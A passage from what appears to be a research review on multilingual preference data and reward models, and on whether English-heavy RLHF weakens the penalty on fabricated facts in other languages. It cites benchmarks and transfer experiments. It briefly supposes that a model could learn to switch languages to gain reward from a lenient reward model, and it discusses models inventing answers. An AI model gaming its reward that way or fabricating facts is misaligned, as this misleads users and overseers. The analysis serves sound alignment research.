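*Language Chain in Alignment* shows how easily translation can produce preference data. It took 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and used a GPT-5 model to translate the prompt and both answers into each of the five languages. The translated pairs kept the rankings from GPT-4's ratings of the English answers, so nobody judged the Swahili or Korean answers.

Translation preserves the truth of most statements, but not of those that depend on where the reader lives. For example, an English prompt might ask which number to dial for an ambulance, with "911" as the preferred answer and "119", which is wrong in the United States, as the rejected one. A translator would leave both numbers unchanged, so the Korean pair would train the model to prefer "911", even though the correct number in South Korea is 119.

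A pair that ranks "I don't have reliable information about this" above an invented birth year survives translation much better, because admitting ignorance is as honest in Korean as in English. This matters for the hypothesis because a developer with English comparisons that penalise fabrication can translate them into any language the translator handles well. Translation also carries over the weaknesses of the English judgements, including any habit of rewarding confident answers that nobody checked. Careless translation can also turn "probably 1952" into "1952", which removes the difference that the judge rewarded.

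Aakanksha and colleagues tried to avoid stilted translations. They translated 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and preferred answers, discarded the rejected answers, and had Command R+, a multilingual model, write a fresh answer in each language. GPT-4 then chose between the translated answer and the fresh one. It preferred the fresh answer in 56% of cases overall, and in around 70% for most of the languages. This probably teaches a model to write more naturally, but the new pairs don't preserve the reason for the original preference. If the rejected English answer lost because it contained a false claim, the new pair doesn't reflect that, and a fluent answer with an error can beat an accurate one that reads like a translation.

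### AI judges

An AI judge costs little and works in any language the model can read. Dang and colleagues used a reward model as the judge for their 23 languages. Aakanksha and colleagues justify using GPT-4 as a judge by citing earlier work in which its choices correlated with human choices in several languages.

Galatolo and Beloucif are more doubtful. They asked instruction-tuned models to label existing comparisons and measured how often they matched the original labels. Qwen 3 14B, the largest model they tried, matched 90% of the labels in Nectar and 71% in UltraFeedback, but only 47% in HH-RLHF, which is no better than chance. The smallest models, with around a billion parameters or fewer, were at chance on all three datasets. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 labelled both Nectar and UltraFeedback, whereas people labelled HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF is also noisy. Even human annotators agreed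 only about 63% of the time, so no judge could have scored very high on it. Still, the pattern suggests that AI judges reproduce one another's preferences more easily than those of people.

Galatolo and Beloucif also looked at the internal activations of models reading PRISM, whose participants come from many countries. In a pretrained model, preferred and rejected answers produced distinct average activations. After SFT and preference training, the difference shrank or vanished on PRISM but grew on standard English datasets. They conclude that models trained on mainstream preferences make poor judges for other populations. PRISM is 99% English, so this is evidence about cultural differences, not about whether an AI judge can recognise a false statement in Bengali. "Low-resource" in their title refers to a shortage of labelled comparisons, not to languages with little text.

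### Whether judges have anything to check against

In a language with few reference works or newspapers online, even raters who are willing to check claims may not find enough sources to reach the 40% checking rate that the earlier birth-year example required.

The 13 languages of HelpSteer3-Preference are all widely used, and its annotators could write English, so they could search in two languages. This helps when English sources cover the subject. But a Swahili speaker judging an answer about a district official may find nothing in either language if the only record is on paper in a local office, and then can no more verify the answer than a rater who has no time to check.

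New comparisons by native speakers are therefore not always an improvement. Where sources are scarce, they could reward confident invention, which checked translations of English pairs would penalise. But translated pairs leave out the local subjects on which a model is most likely to lack knowledge. A developer could cover those subjects and still have answers checked by giving native annotators a reference answer or source document with each local question, so that they don't have to find sources themselves. Local archives or officials would have to supply some of that material.

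### What developers disclose

All these figures concern data that somebody chose to publish. OpenAI reported the size and English share of InstructGPT's data in 2022, but less information is available about later commercial models. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 top-ranked models with published technical reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language. Meta's Llama 3 report includes adversarial testing results for eight languages, and others have since adapted the model to languages outside that list, such as Indonesian.

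A developer can report multilingual safety training without saying how many comparisons it has in each language, who judged them, or whether they began as English text. Termignon and colleagues think commercial providers probably collect large amounts of multilingual data from their users and do not release it. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists as annotators. The open datasets therefore show only the minimum amount of preference data that exists in each language. The largest commercial models may have far more French or even Swahili data than the table shows. That their preference data are English-heavy is a plausible inference, but outsiders cannot check it.

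### The languages that safety researchers study

Published research on language model safety also leans towards English. Yong and colleagues searched for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety" and collected nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They discarded 28% as off-topic. Their yearly counts for the rest add up to 218 papers, of which 169, or 78%, covered only English.

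The imbalance is growing in absolute terms, as English-only papers outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. But the English-only share fell over the same period, from six of seven papers to 77% of 153, so research on other languages has roughly kept pace. Chinese comes second, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Swahili appears mostly in papers that cover many languages at once, which leaves little room to examine how a model fails in any one of them.

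In the survey, alignment and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safety training) had the widest gaps between English and other languages. The alignment category includes work on RLHF methods, so the research closest to the hypothesis is also some of the most English-heavy. English-only papers were also the most common in factuality and hallucination, as in every other category. The survey is less reliable there, because its search would have missed any paper about wrong answers whose abstract didn't mention safety.

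Yong and colleagues also checked whether papers state which languages they studied. Every paper on another language did, but 50.6% of the English-only papers never mentioned English. Readers of those papers have to work out from the test data that a result about hallucination or preference training was shown only for English.

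## How reward models score answers in other languages

A shortage of Swahili comparisons weakens the penalty for fabrication only if it makes the rewards for Swahili answers less reliable. Researchers usually test reliability by checking whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. A few have also compared scores across languages.

### Ranking the better answer

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built the first multilingual test of this kind, M-RewardBench. They started from RewardBench, an English collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated most of it into 23 languages. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing gives a pairwise accuracy of 50%.

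They tested 25 reward models of three kinds. Classifier reward models return a single number, as InstructGPT's did. Generative reward models are language models that read the answers and write a judgement. Implicit reward models are language models trained with DPO, whose probabilities supply the rewards. Outside English, the accuracy of generative models fell by 3% on average and by 6% at worst. The accuracy of classifier and implicit models fell by more than 8% on average and by more than 13% at worst. The drop for classifiers matters most for RLHF, because generative models need over 100 times as much computation per judgement, which makes them much less practical for training, according to Wang and colleagues.

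Some models did far worse than the average for their type. In the chat category, the classifier URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 21 points and the DPO-trained Tülu 2 13B lost 20, while GPT-4 Turbo lost less than 2. URM's overall accuracy ranged from 79.8% in Spanish to 64.0% in Hebrew. Reward models tended to do better in languages with more available data. The test includes Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian but not Swahili, Bengali or Hausa, where the losses could be larger.

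Accounts differ on how the researchers translated the benchmark. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026), a later study that uses the benchmark, describes the text as professionally translated by people. According to the original paper, the researchers used Google Translate, and people then checked the translations and removed prompts with several errors or with concepts specific to English.

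A poor translation can lower a reward model's accuracy even if the model judges the language well. When Gureja and colleagues used a weaker translation system, accuracy was 1% to 3% lower. They also asked native speakers to choose between the answers. After cleaning, the speakers agreed with the benchmark's labels on 94.2% of the Hindi pairs they saw, 95.3% of the Indonesian ones and 98.0% of the Spanish ones. English speakers would presumably dispute some labels too, but errors in translation and labelling could account for much of a 3% drop, though they are less likely to explain a drop of 20 points.

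The benchmark is also a weak test of fabrication, because none of its categories isolates false statements of fact. Half of its prompts are reasoning tasks in mathematics and code, where the top ten models lost only about 2 points outside English. They lost about 6 points in each of the other three main categories: chat, safety and "chat-hard", which includes prompts designed to mislead a judge. The small loss in reasoning may understate the models' difficulty with other languages. Wang and colleagues point out that the correct mathematics answers in RewardBench put the result in a box, while the wrong ones put it after a heading. A reward model could use this difference to pick the correct answer in any language.

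### Newer reward models

Newer models have narrowed the gap. *CroCo* (2026) reports that the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B outperforms the benchmark's original baselines. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained generative reward models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. They collected existing data on preferences, general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety, and had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, write its reasoning and a verdict for each example. They kept only the examples it judged correctly both when reasoning in English and when reasoning in the example's language, then removed those that a smaller model solved consistently.

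The table shows their accuracy figures for several generative models on RewardBench and on the translated version.

| Model | Languages of its judge training | English | 23 other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | No specific judge training | 89.72% | 88.46% | 1.26 |
| R3-Qwen3-14B | English | 91.00% | 88.07% | 2.93 |
| MR3-Qwen3-14B | 72 languages | 90.79% | 89.18% | 1.61 |
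| Nemotron 49B, English | English | 88.72% | 88.25% | 0.47 |
| Nemotron 49B, multilingual | English and others | 89.62% | 89.03% | 0.59 |

These figures only weakly support the claim that scarce preference data lead to a poor reward signal. English-only training widened Qwen3-14B's gap from 1.3 to 2.9 points, while multilingual training widened it only to 1.6. But the two resulting models, R3 and MR3, also differ in how much data they were trained on. The two Nemotron models have almost the same small gap, although one was trained only on English comparisons. If a language model already reads a language well, most of what it learns about judging English answers seems to carry over to that language.

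That may not hold for every language or task. The multilingual Nemotron and MR3-Qwen3-14B score nearly the same on M-RewardBench, but on MM-Eval, another test covering 18 languages, Nemotron scores 76.3% and MR3 86.1%. *Lost in Translation* tested 22 judges that handle images as well as text, across 25 languages, and found that they also vary substantially between languages.

### Recognising a false fact

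A reward model can penalise an invented birth year only if it has learned the correct one or can detect that the answer is probably a guess. Of the tests that Anugraha and colleagues used, INCLUDE comes closest to measuring whether a model has learned such facts. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions about general and regional knowledge in 44 languages.

MR3-Qwen3-14B answered 70.6% of the INCLUDE questions correctly and scored 89.2% on M-RewardBench. These scores are not directly comparable, because guessing earns 25% on INCLUDE and 50% on M-RewardBench, which uses pairs of answers. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest, it knew about 61% of the answers on INCLUDE and 78% on M-RewardBench. A reward model that judges answers well in general can therefore be much less reliable when the choice depends on a fact. INCLUDE has no matching English questions, so these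 results don't show how much of this weakness is specific to other languages.

Training Qwen3-14B as a judge added little knowledge, raising its score on INCLUDE by 0.9 points. Without that training, the 14B model scored 8.2 points higher than the 4B model, so size and pretraining appear to matter much more. More Swahili comparisons would not teach a reward model the birth years of thousands of officials. If the reward signal for Swahili facts is weak, part of the cause may therefore be gaps in the reward model's own knowledge, which the hypothesis would wrongly attribute to preference data.

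A reward model could still penalise a guess even if it can't tell whether the guess is correct. It could learn to score a precise year for an obscure person lower than "I don't have reliable information about this." Preference data can teach this habit, which may carry over between languages more easily than facts do. INCLUDE does not test the habit, because none of its questions pairs an invented answer with an admission of ignorance.

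A generative judge can also reason in English about an answer in another language. MR3 models were most accurate when their instructions and reasoning were both in English. Human reviewers rated the factual correctness of the reasoning in the training data at 2.97 out of 3 when it was in English and 2.87 when it was in the language of the example. A classifier writes no reasoning, so it can't use English reasoning to compensate for weak Swahili.

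The choice of reward model also affected what another model learned. Anugraha and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with DPO, using either MR3-Qwen3-14B or the multilingual Nemotron to pick the preferred answers. Across 23 languages, an AI judge preferred the original model's answers to those of GPT-4.1-mini 39.1% of the time. This rose to 47.0% after training with Nemotron and 45.2% with MR3. But MR3 improved factual accuracy more. Accuracy on INCLUDE's four-option questions rose from 65.0% to 68.8% with MR3 and to 66.1% with Nemotron. These questions don't test whether a model decides to answer at all, so the experiment does not show whether fabrication fell.

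### Length and formatting

Wang and colleagues fitted two reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one to HelpSteer3's English preference comparisons and the other to its non-English ones. They tested both on RM-Bench, an English benchmark that checks for factual errors more directly than M-RewardBench does. For its chat section, the benchmark's creators had GPT-4o write a correct answer and then inserted errors, sometimes changing a single word. People verified which version was correct.

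The multilingual reward model chose the correct chat answer 86.2% of the time, and the English reward model did so 75.4% of the time. The difference comes largely from how they respond to style. RM-Bench includes short, long and formatted versions of the answers. When the correct and wrong answers were both short, both reward models were right about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English model and 78.3% for the multilingual model. When the wrong answer also had headings, lists or bold text, accuracy was 54.9% for the English model and 76.7% for the multilingual model.

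The benchmark groups pairs by whether style favours the wrong answer ("hard") or the correct one ("easy"). The English model scored 71.1% on hard pairs and the multilingual model 80.0%. On easy pairs the English model scored higher, at 92.1% against 86.5%, because its bias towards longer answers favoured the correct ones.

A preference for length could encourage fabrication, because a model can admit in one sentence that it knows nothing about a district official but can fill a page with an invented account of his career. In these results, the English comparisons protected less against long, wrong answers than the multilingual ones did, contrary to the assumption behind the hypothesis.

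Language may not be the reason, however, because the two sets of comparisons also have different annotators and prompts. The multilingual model was also worse on the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, another English test, scoring 66.2% against the English model's 70.8%. Both benchmarks are in English, so neither shows how strongly length affects the English reward model's scores for Swahili answers. Adding multilingual data to the English data did not remove the problem, as a reward model fitted to all of HelpSteer3 scored 71.9% on hard pairs, barely above the English model.

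### Scores for the same answer in different languages

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which answer in a pair scores higher, so a reward model could add ten points to every Hindi answer without changing its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues looked for such shifts by having eight evaluators score the worse answer from each M-RewardBench pair in English and 22 other languages. Four were language models prompted to give a score from 1 to 5, and four were classifier reward models.

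All eight models scored the same content differently depending on its language. The prompted models' scores averaged 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The researchers rescaled each reward model's scores so that one unit was one standard deviation. The average rescaled scores ranged from −0.54 in English to 0.54 in Greek.

The reward models gave higher scores in languages with less text on the web. The rank correlation between a language's average reward and its share of pages in Common Crawl, a large web archive, was −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation was weaker for the prompted models. Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, also scored languages with less text higher.

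The shifts have a large effect when a developer accepts every answer that scores above a fixed threshold. With the threshold at the median score, the share of answers accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. On the safety prompts, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so rankings alone would show a much smaller difference.

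One prompt is "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The better answer challenges the premise, and the worse one accepts it. The reward model scored the better answer higher in both English and Ukrainian, but it gave the worse answer −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

Zhou and colleagues stress that pairwise accuracy often exceeds 90%, but in their detailed results the eight evaluators averaged between 80% and 91% across chat and safety. URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B ranked 97% of chat pairs correctly in English but only 56% in Hebrew, close to guessing. Skywork-LLaMA-8B fell from 99% to 74%. All four reward models had their highest accuracy in English in both categories, with one tie. These losses in ranking may matter more for the hypothesis than the generous scores.

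The generous scores have two possible explanations, which the study cannot fully separate because it scored only the worse answers. Suppose a reward model gives good English answers +1 and bad ones −1. If it scores all Hindi answers higher, it might give good ones +1.5 and bad ones −0.5. If it is less able to tell good Hindi answers from bad, it might give good ones +0.5 and bad ones −0.5. The bad answers get −0.5 in both cases, but the gap between good and bad narrows only in the second. Scoring the better answers as well would show which explanation is right.

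Translation may also have contributed to these differences. Only the English answers are originals, and a translation system can fix awkward wording in a bad answer. That might help explain why English scored lowest, but not why Greek scored so much higher than French, since both are translations.

### Whether uncertainty explains the higher scores

Zhou and colleagues suspected that reward models give higher scores when they are less certain what a good answer looks like. To test this, they used the language model underlying each reward model to measure how improbable each answer was. They added up the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word).

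Averaged over all reward models and categories, languages with more surprising answers got higher rewards, with a rank correlation of +0.81. Other measures of uncertainty gave similar results. For two of the prompted models, the researchers sampled five judgements of each answer and measured how much the judgements differed. Languages with larger differences had higher scores, with correlations of +0.68 and +0.65.

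The correlation between surprise and reward was less consistent when the researchers analysed each reward model and category separately. It averaged only 0.38, and it was −0.66 for one model on reasoning tasks. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and category, knowing the language still improved the prediction of the score after accounting for surprise.

Comparing answers within one language is more informative about fabrication, because it can show whether reward models favor unfamiliar claims, which might raise the scores of invented details. In chat, three of the four models tended to give more surprising answers lower scores, although the trend was not statistically significant for most languages. The higher scores seem to apply to a language as a whole rather than to surprising answers within it. Surprise is an imperfect measure, because longer answers accumulate more of it.

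### Which differences would change a model's honesty

A simple model shows which of these differences would affect training. Suppose that the reward for an answer in a given language is

reward = a + b × q + noise,

where q is the answer's quality. The offset a is the leniency that applies to every answer in that language. The slope b is the number of points that one extra unit of quality earns. The noise covers errors specific to an answer. If noise is zero, the exact solution for RLHF gives

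odds of an honest answer = starting odds × e^(b × (q_honest − q_fabricated) / β).

The offset cancels because it adds the same constant to every answer's score, but the slope does not cancel. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model is equally likely to give an honest or a dishonest answer before training, the honest answer is 2 units better, and β is 1. With an English slope of 1, training makes 88% of answers honest.

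The table shows what happens if the reward model behaves differently in Swahili. In the row with noise, the honest answer leads by 3 points on three quarters of the questions and trails by 1 point on the rest, so its average lead is still 2 points.

| Reward model in Swahili | Pairwise accuracy | Honest answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in English | 100% | 88% |
| Every score 3 points higher | 100% | 88% |
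| Half the slope | 100% | 73% |
| Same slope, with noise | 75% | 78% |
| No slope | 50% (chance) | 50% |

Halving the slope does more harm here than adding noise, but it leaves pairwise accuracy perfect. A benchmark such as M-RewardBench can therefore miss a weak reward signal as well as a lenient one. It detects noise, but it detects a low slope only when the noise is large enough to reverse some rankings.

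Results from Zhou and colleagues allow a rough estimate of real slopes. After they subtracted each language's average, reward scores had a standard deviation of 5.92 in English and about 4.7 in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. If Persian scores are at least as noisy as English ones, the Persian slope is at most 79% of the English slope. In the example, a slope of 0.79 would reduce the share of honest answers from 88% to 83%. The slope for honesty could be higher or lower, because this estimate is for general quality and uses only the worse answers.

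They also found that 81% of the variation in these centred scores was common to all languages and 19% depended on the combination of answer and language. The 19% includes both differences in slope and noise. Because most of the variation is shared, scoring is unlikely to fail completely in the non-English languages tested.

The training method can also change the result. Wang and colleagues trained language models with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt. This removes the offset between languages but not the difference in slope. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), another common method, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If Swahili scores have half the slope of English scores and no noise, GRPO restores the full signal, and training proceeds as it would in English.

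However, GRPO cannot remove noise. If a reward model cannot distinguish honest from fabricated Swahili answers at all, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies its random errors. GRPO also doesn't help if the slope is low only for honesty. A reward model might easily distinguish fluent from broken Swahili but do poorly at distinguishing true claims from false ones. Fluency would then dominate the rescaled rewards, and training would do little to discourage the language model from inventing facts.

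### Where leniency still has an effect

The offset cancels only when training compares answers in the same language. If a model can choose its language, it can earn a higher reward by switching to one with a higher offset. With β at 1, an offset one point higher multiplies the odds of answering in that language by about 2.7. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RLHF might teach models to raise their rewards this way, but they did not test it. Developers can counteract the incentive by penalising replies in the wrong language, as HelpSteer3 instructed its annotators to do.

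Leniency is more likely to affect honesty when developers use a reward model to select examples for SFT. If a developer generated equal numbers of poor answers to safety prompts in English and Ukrainian, nearly three times as many Ukrainian answers as English ones would pass Skywork-LLaMA-8B's threshold. Subtracting each language's average score before filtering would help, since it reduced the average difference in acceptance rates for reward models from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points in tests by Zhou and colleagues.

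If the same leniency applies to invented facts, an unadjusted filter would let more fabrications into the Ukrainian training examples. The model would then be less likely to answer honestly in Ukrainian when preference training begins. A researcher comparing checkpoints would attribute the gap to SFT, even though a reward model trained mostly on English preferences helped cause it.

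## What English preference training changes in other languages

A reward model's faults affect users only once a developer has trained a language model on its scores. The developer may train the language model on English comparisons alone, or on Swahili answers scored by a reward model fitted to English comparisons. Researchers have tested both methods, but they have usually checked whether answers improved overall and seldom whether they became more truthful.

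### Training on English comparisons alone

In an early test on many languages, Dang and colleagues started with Aya 23 8B, a model that had gone through SFT in 23 languages but no preference training. They trained it separately on comparisons for 50,000 English prompts, 50,000 prompts spread over five languages, and 50,000 spread over all 23. They tried both DPO and the reinforcement learning method RLOO on each mixture. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on 200 instructions per language.

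Such tests usually report a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the trained model's answer. Because the judge here, GPT-4 Turbo, could also declare a tie, the margin of wins over losses shows the improvement more clearly. After English-only DPO, the margin was 18.5 percentage points in English but averaged only 2.0 in the other 22 languages. After English-only RLOO, it was 9.0 points in English and 7.3 in the other languages, so most of RLOO's smaller improvement carried over. Dang and colleagues think RLOO's improvement transferred better because RLOO trains on answers the model generates, whereas DPO uses a fixed set. With 200 prompts, each English margin has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the proportion of each improvement that carried over is only a rough estimate.

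Spreading the prompts over English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese raised RLOO's margin in the 18 untrained languages to 19.4 points. Dang and colleagues conclude that multilingual models need multilingual preference data. However, the advantage may reflect style more than truthfulness. Each non-English prompt was paired with one answer that the multilingual model Command R+ wrote directly in the language and one that was machine-translated from a different model's English answer. The reward model ranked the translation lower in 91% of cases. A model can learn from such pairs to avoid text that reads like a translation without learning anything about false claims.

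DPO carried over much better in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which studied a version of Llama 3 8B trained with SFT on the UltraChat dataset and then DPO on UltraFeedback's English comparisons. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, with win rates adjusted for answer length. DPO raised the English win rate from 9.0% to 17.2% and the average for Spanish, Russian, German and French from 4.7% to 11.0%, a gain about 77% as large as the one in English.

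The models' different starting points may explain the contrast with Aya. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) reports that UltraChat is 99.9% English, so English DPO may have taught Llama general assistant habits that it still lacked in every language. Aya had already learnt many of these habits from examples in 23 languages. This explanation remains a guess because the studies also used different preference data and tests.

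Ryan and colleagues give another reason to look at SFT. They followed models built on Llama 2 and Mistral from pretraining through SFT and preference training. In one test, covering nine languages, models had to extract the answer to a question from a passage. Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six. All four finished assistants did worse in Bengali than the pretrained models, by 0.8% to 12.7%.

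The researchers trace these differences to the SFT data. About 13% of Tülu's examples were in languages other than English, although its developers meant it as an English assistant. But only 71 of about 1.3 million examples were in Bengali, and Zephyr's data had none. English dialects showed a similar pattern. When the models had to guess a secret word from the transcript of a game, SFT on UltraChat raised Mistral's accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. Preference training changed accuracy far less. A gap in a finished model may therefore come mostly from the language of the SFT examples.

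*CroCo* compares English with other languages more directly. EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, generated 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and an English-trained reward model scored them. Each DPO pair combined the best answer to a prompt with a clearly worse one. *CroCo* ran this process once with English prompts and once with prompts translated into the language of the test, then measured the model on reading comprehension, knowledge and other language tasks.

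Training in the test language worked better for German, French, Italian and Dutch, while English training worked better for Danish and Spanish. The average gain was 0.85 points with translated prompts and 0.38 with English ones. Without Italian, the averages are 0.30 and 0.60, so Italian accounts for the whole advantage of translated prompts. The language of the comparisons therefore made little consistent difference for these European languages.

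English training on reasoning tasks can carry over well to other languages when the reward is equally reliable in all of them. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models with GRPO on problems whose answers a program can check. Training in English raised accuracy on these tasks by 25.9 points in English and by an average of 21.2 points in the ten other languages, which they used in separate training runs.

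The table compares the results of English-only training. The last column divides the average gain in other languages by the gain in English.

| Training | Measure | Gain in English | Average gain elsewhere | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Aya 23 8B (Dang and colleagues) | Wins minus losses | 18.5 | 2.0 | 11% |
| RLOO, Aya 23 8B (Dang and colleagues) | Wins minus losses | 9.0 | 7.3 | 81% |
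| DPO, Llama 3 8B (Yang and colleagues) | Win rate, adjusted for length | 8.2 | 6.3 | 77% |
| GRPO, nine models (Dobler and colleagues) | Accuracy on reasoning tasks | 25.9 | 21.2 | 82% |

Some languages have larger losses than these averages. In the experiments by Dobler and colleagues, English training raised German accuracy by 22.9 points, close to the 26.4 points from training in German. It raised Swahili accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 32.2 from training in Swahili. The models also received a reward for reasoning in English, which may have helped the gains carry over. Some combinations of model and training language caused severe losses on other tasks or in other languages.

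### English reward models in other languages

A developer who has only English preference data can still train a model on its Swahili answers by scoring them with an English-trained reward model. Wu and colleagues tested this approach in *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024). According to Dang and colleagues, Wu's team fitted reward models to preference data in one language and used them to train language models in another. The reward models transferred consistently when they were built on a multilingual model. According to *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025), Wu's experiments covered only simple tasks and an older type of model architecture.

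Hong and colleagues collected 86,000 English comparisons from five datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained separate reward models on each version, using Llama and Qwen models with three billion parameters, and tested them on translated versions of RewardBench. In all eight combinations of model and language, the English reward model's average accuracy was 2.6 to 6.0 points higher than that of the reward model trained in the test language.

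Much of this advantage comes from reasoning tasks, where the English reward model based on Llama was 26.7 points more accurate in Chinese than the one trained on Chinese. Accuracy on reasoning tasks would be a poor guide to honesty even without the formatting cues in RewardBench's mathematics questions. Across the other three categories, the average advantage shrinks to less than two points in Korean and reverses in Chinese. On Chinese chat, the English reward model based on Llama was right 54.7% of the time, close to chance, against 68.7% for the one trained on Chinese. The comparison also favours English because only the English training data were free of translation errors. It does not show how preference data written and judged by Chinese speakers would have performed.

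Hong and colleagues attribute the advantage of training on English to how little it changes the underlying model. They gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and measured how similar its internal representations were across languages. Training on English changed the underlying model's pattern of similarity least, while training on Korean made the languages look most alike. A reward model that keeps more of what the multilingual model learnt in pretraining should judge unfamiliar languages and tasks better. This explanation fits the accuracy results, but the researchers did not test it by altering the representations directly.

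The English reward models also worked for training. Hong and colleagues translated 10,000 prompts, sampled four answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B and ran DPO on the answers the reward models scored highest and lowest. Training raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo in all four languages, by up to 9.3 points in Spanish. The trained models did at least as well as models trained with scores from a reward model for the same language, with a tie in Chinese.

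Yang and colleagues used their English DPO model as the reward model, scoring each answer by how much DPO had raised its probability. For a Spanish prompt, they sampled ten Spanish answers and scored each as a reply to the English version of the prompt, with an added instruction to answer in Spanish. They then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one for another round of DPO.

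Two rounds of training with 3,000 prompts per language raised the average length-adjusted win rate across English and the four European languages from 12.3% to 18.2%. Gains were less even in a separate experiment with Bengali, Swahili and Thai, which didn't adjust win rates for length. Thai rose from 14.2% to 29.6% and Bengali from 4.4% to 14.1%. Swahili rose only from 3.4% to 6.3%, even though the scoring method was the same and the training included Swahili prompts and answers.

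Yang and colleagues also tried translating the answers into English before scoring them. On 100 pairs of answers per language, these scores agreed with GPT-4o's choices 46% to 48% of the time in the four European languages, no better than chance. Scoring the original answers against English prompts gave 61% to 69% agreement, but the researchers had used those same scores to choose the pairs, which favours this method. Training on the scores from the translated answers made the model worse in every language except English.

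They suspect that translation distorted the answers. The 8B model did its own translating, so the result may reflect that model's translations more than translation in general. The result also concerns overall quality, not factual accuracy alone. A translator can spoil an answer's style and still leave the birth year "1952" intact, so checking facts through English could work even where judging style through English fails. Judges that reason in English about the original answer, like those of Anugraha and colleagues, don't translate it.

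The main experiments in *CroCo* cover two models and seven languages: English, Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The reward model was trained only on English preference data but was built on the multilingual Qwen3-8B. After joint DPO in all seven languages, an AI judge preferred EuroLLM-9B's new answers to its pre-DPO answers 54% to 58% of the time, depending on the language, and a second judge did so 51% to 57% of the time. For a smaller model, aya-3B, the first judge preferred the new answers 56% to 66% of the time, but the second preferred the old answers in English and Danish.

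Scores on the tests with fixed answers improved less. Each model was trained in one language at a time and in all seven together, which gave 14 cases. EuroLLM-9B gained in 10 of them, with changes between −1.3 and +3.6 points. aya-3B gained in seven, never by more than 0.6 points. EuroLLM-9B was also trained separately in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, and a judge preferred the new answers in all four. Every language in the study is European and uses the Latin alphabet, so the results don't cover Hindi, Bengali or the languages of Africa.

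Faults in a reward model do not always carry over to the language model trained with it. Ryan and colleagues had Starling's reward model score answers to 554 opinionated questions about countries and found that it favoured the United States over 99.4% of other countries. The language model trained with it did not seem to show the same bias. Lenient or noisy scores for Swahili answers could likewise affect fabrication less than one would expect from the scores alone.

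### Truthfulness after English preference training

Yang and colleagues included one measure of truthfulness, a multilingual version of TruthfulQA, which contains questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. The MC1 score is how often a model gives the true option the highest probability, and MC2 is how much of its total probability goes to true options. The table shows averages over English, Spanish, Russian, German and French, next to the length-adjusted win rates for the same models.

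| Stage of Llama 3 8B | MC1 | MC2 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 29.1% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| After English DPO | 34.8% | 50.8% | 12.3% |
| After one multilingual round | 34.9% | 51.0% | 16.5% |
| After two multilingual rounds | 34.9% | 50.9% | 18.2% |

English DPO raised the average MC1 score across languages by 5.7 points, more than three times the margin of error reported for each score. English alone would have had to improve by 28.5 points to produce that gain, so truthfulness almost certainly improved in other languages too. The MC1 gain was also much larger than the 1.1-point gain on multilingual MMLU, so better general knowledge is unlikely to explain all of it.

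The multilingual rounds raised the win rate by nearly half but left both TruthfulQA scores almost unchanged. In this experiment, a model could keep improving in the judge's assessment without becoming more truthful.

TruthfulQA is still not a close match for the question about the district official. A model does well on it by rejecting familiar falsehoods, which doesn't require it to detect when it lacks a fact. Both scores are also based on how the model divides its probability among set answers, so they don't measure whether it would invent an answer when writing freely.

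Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, come closer to facts of this sort, although they did not use preference training. They measured whether a model can tell true statements from false ones through the probabilities it gives to words. Take the statement "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya". They calculated how probable the model found it after an introduction announcing a factual statement, and again after one announcing a non-factual statement. Their evidence score is the difference between the logarithms:

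evidence = log P(statement | factual introduction) − log P(statement | non-factual introduction)

A positive score means the statement fits the factual introduction better. Anything that changes a statement's probability after both introductions, such as a rare word, tends to cancel out. The researchers tested the score with AUROC, the chance that a true statement scores higher than a false one, where 50% is guessing. AUROC averaged 78% in English, 71% in German, 60% in Thai and 58% in Hindi across models with up to 14 billion parameters. The statements were translations of one another, so the models had information in English that they could barely use in Hindi.

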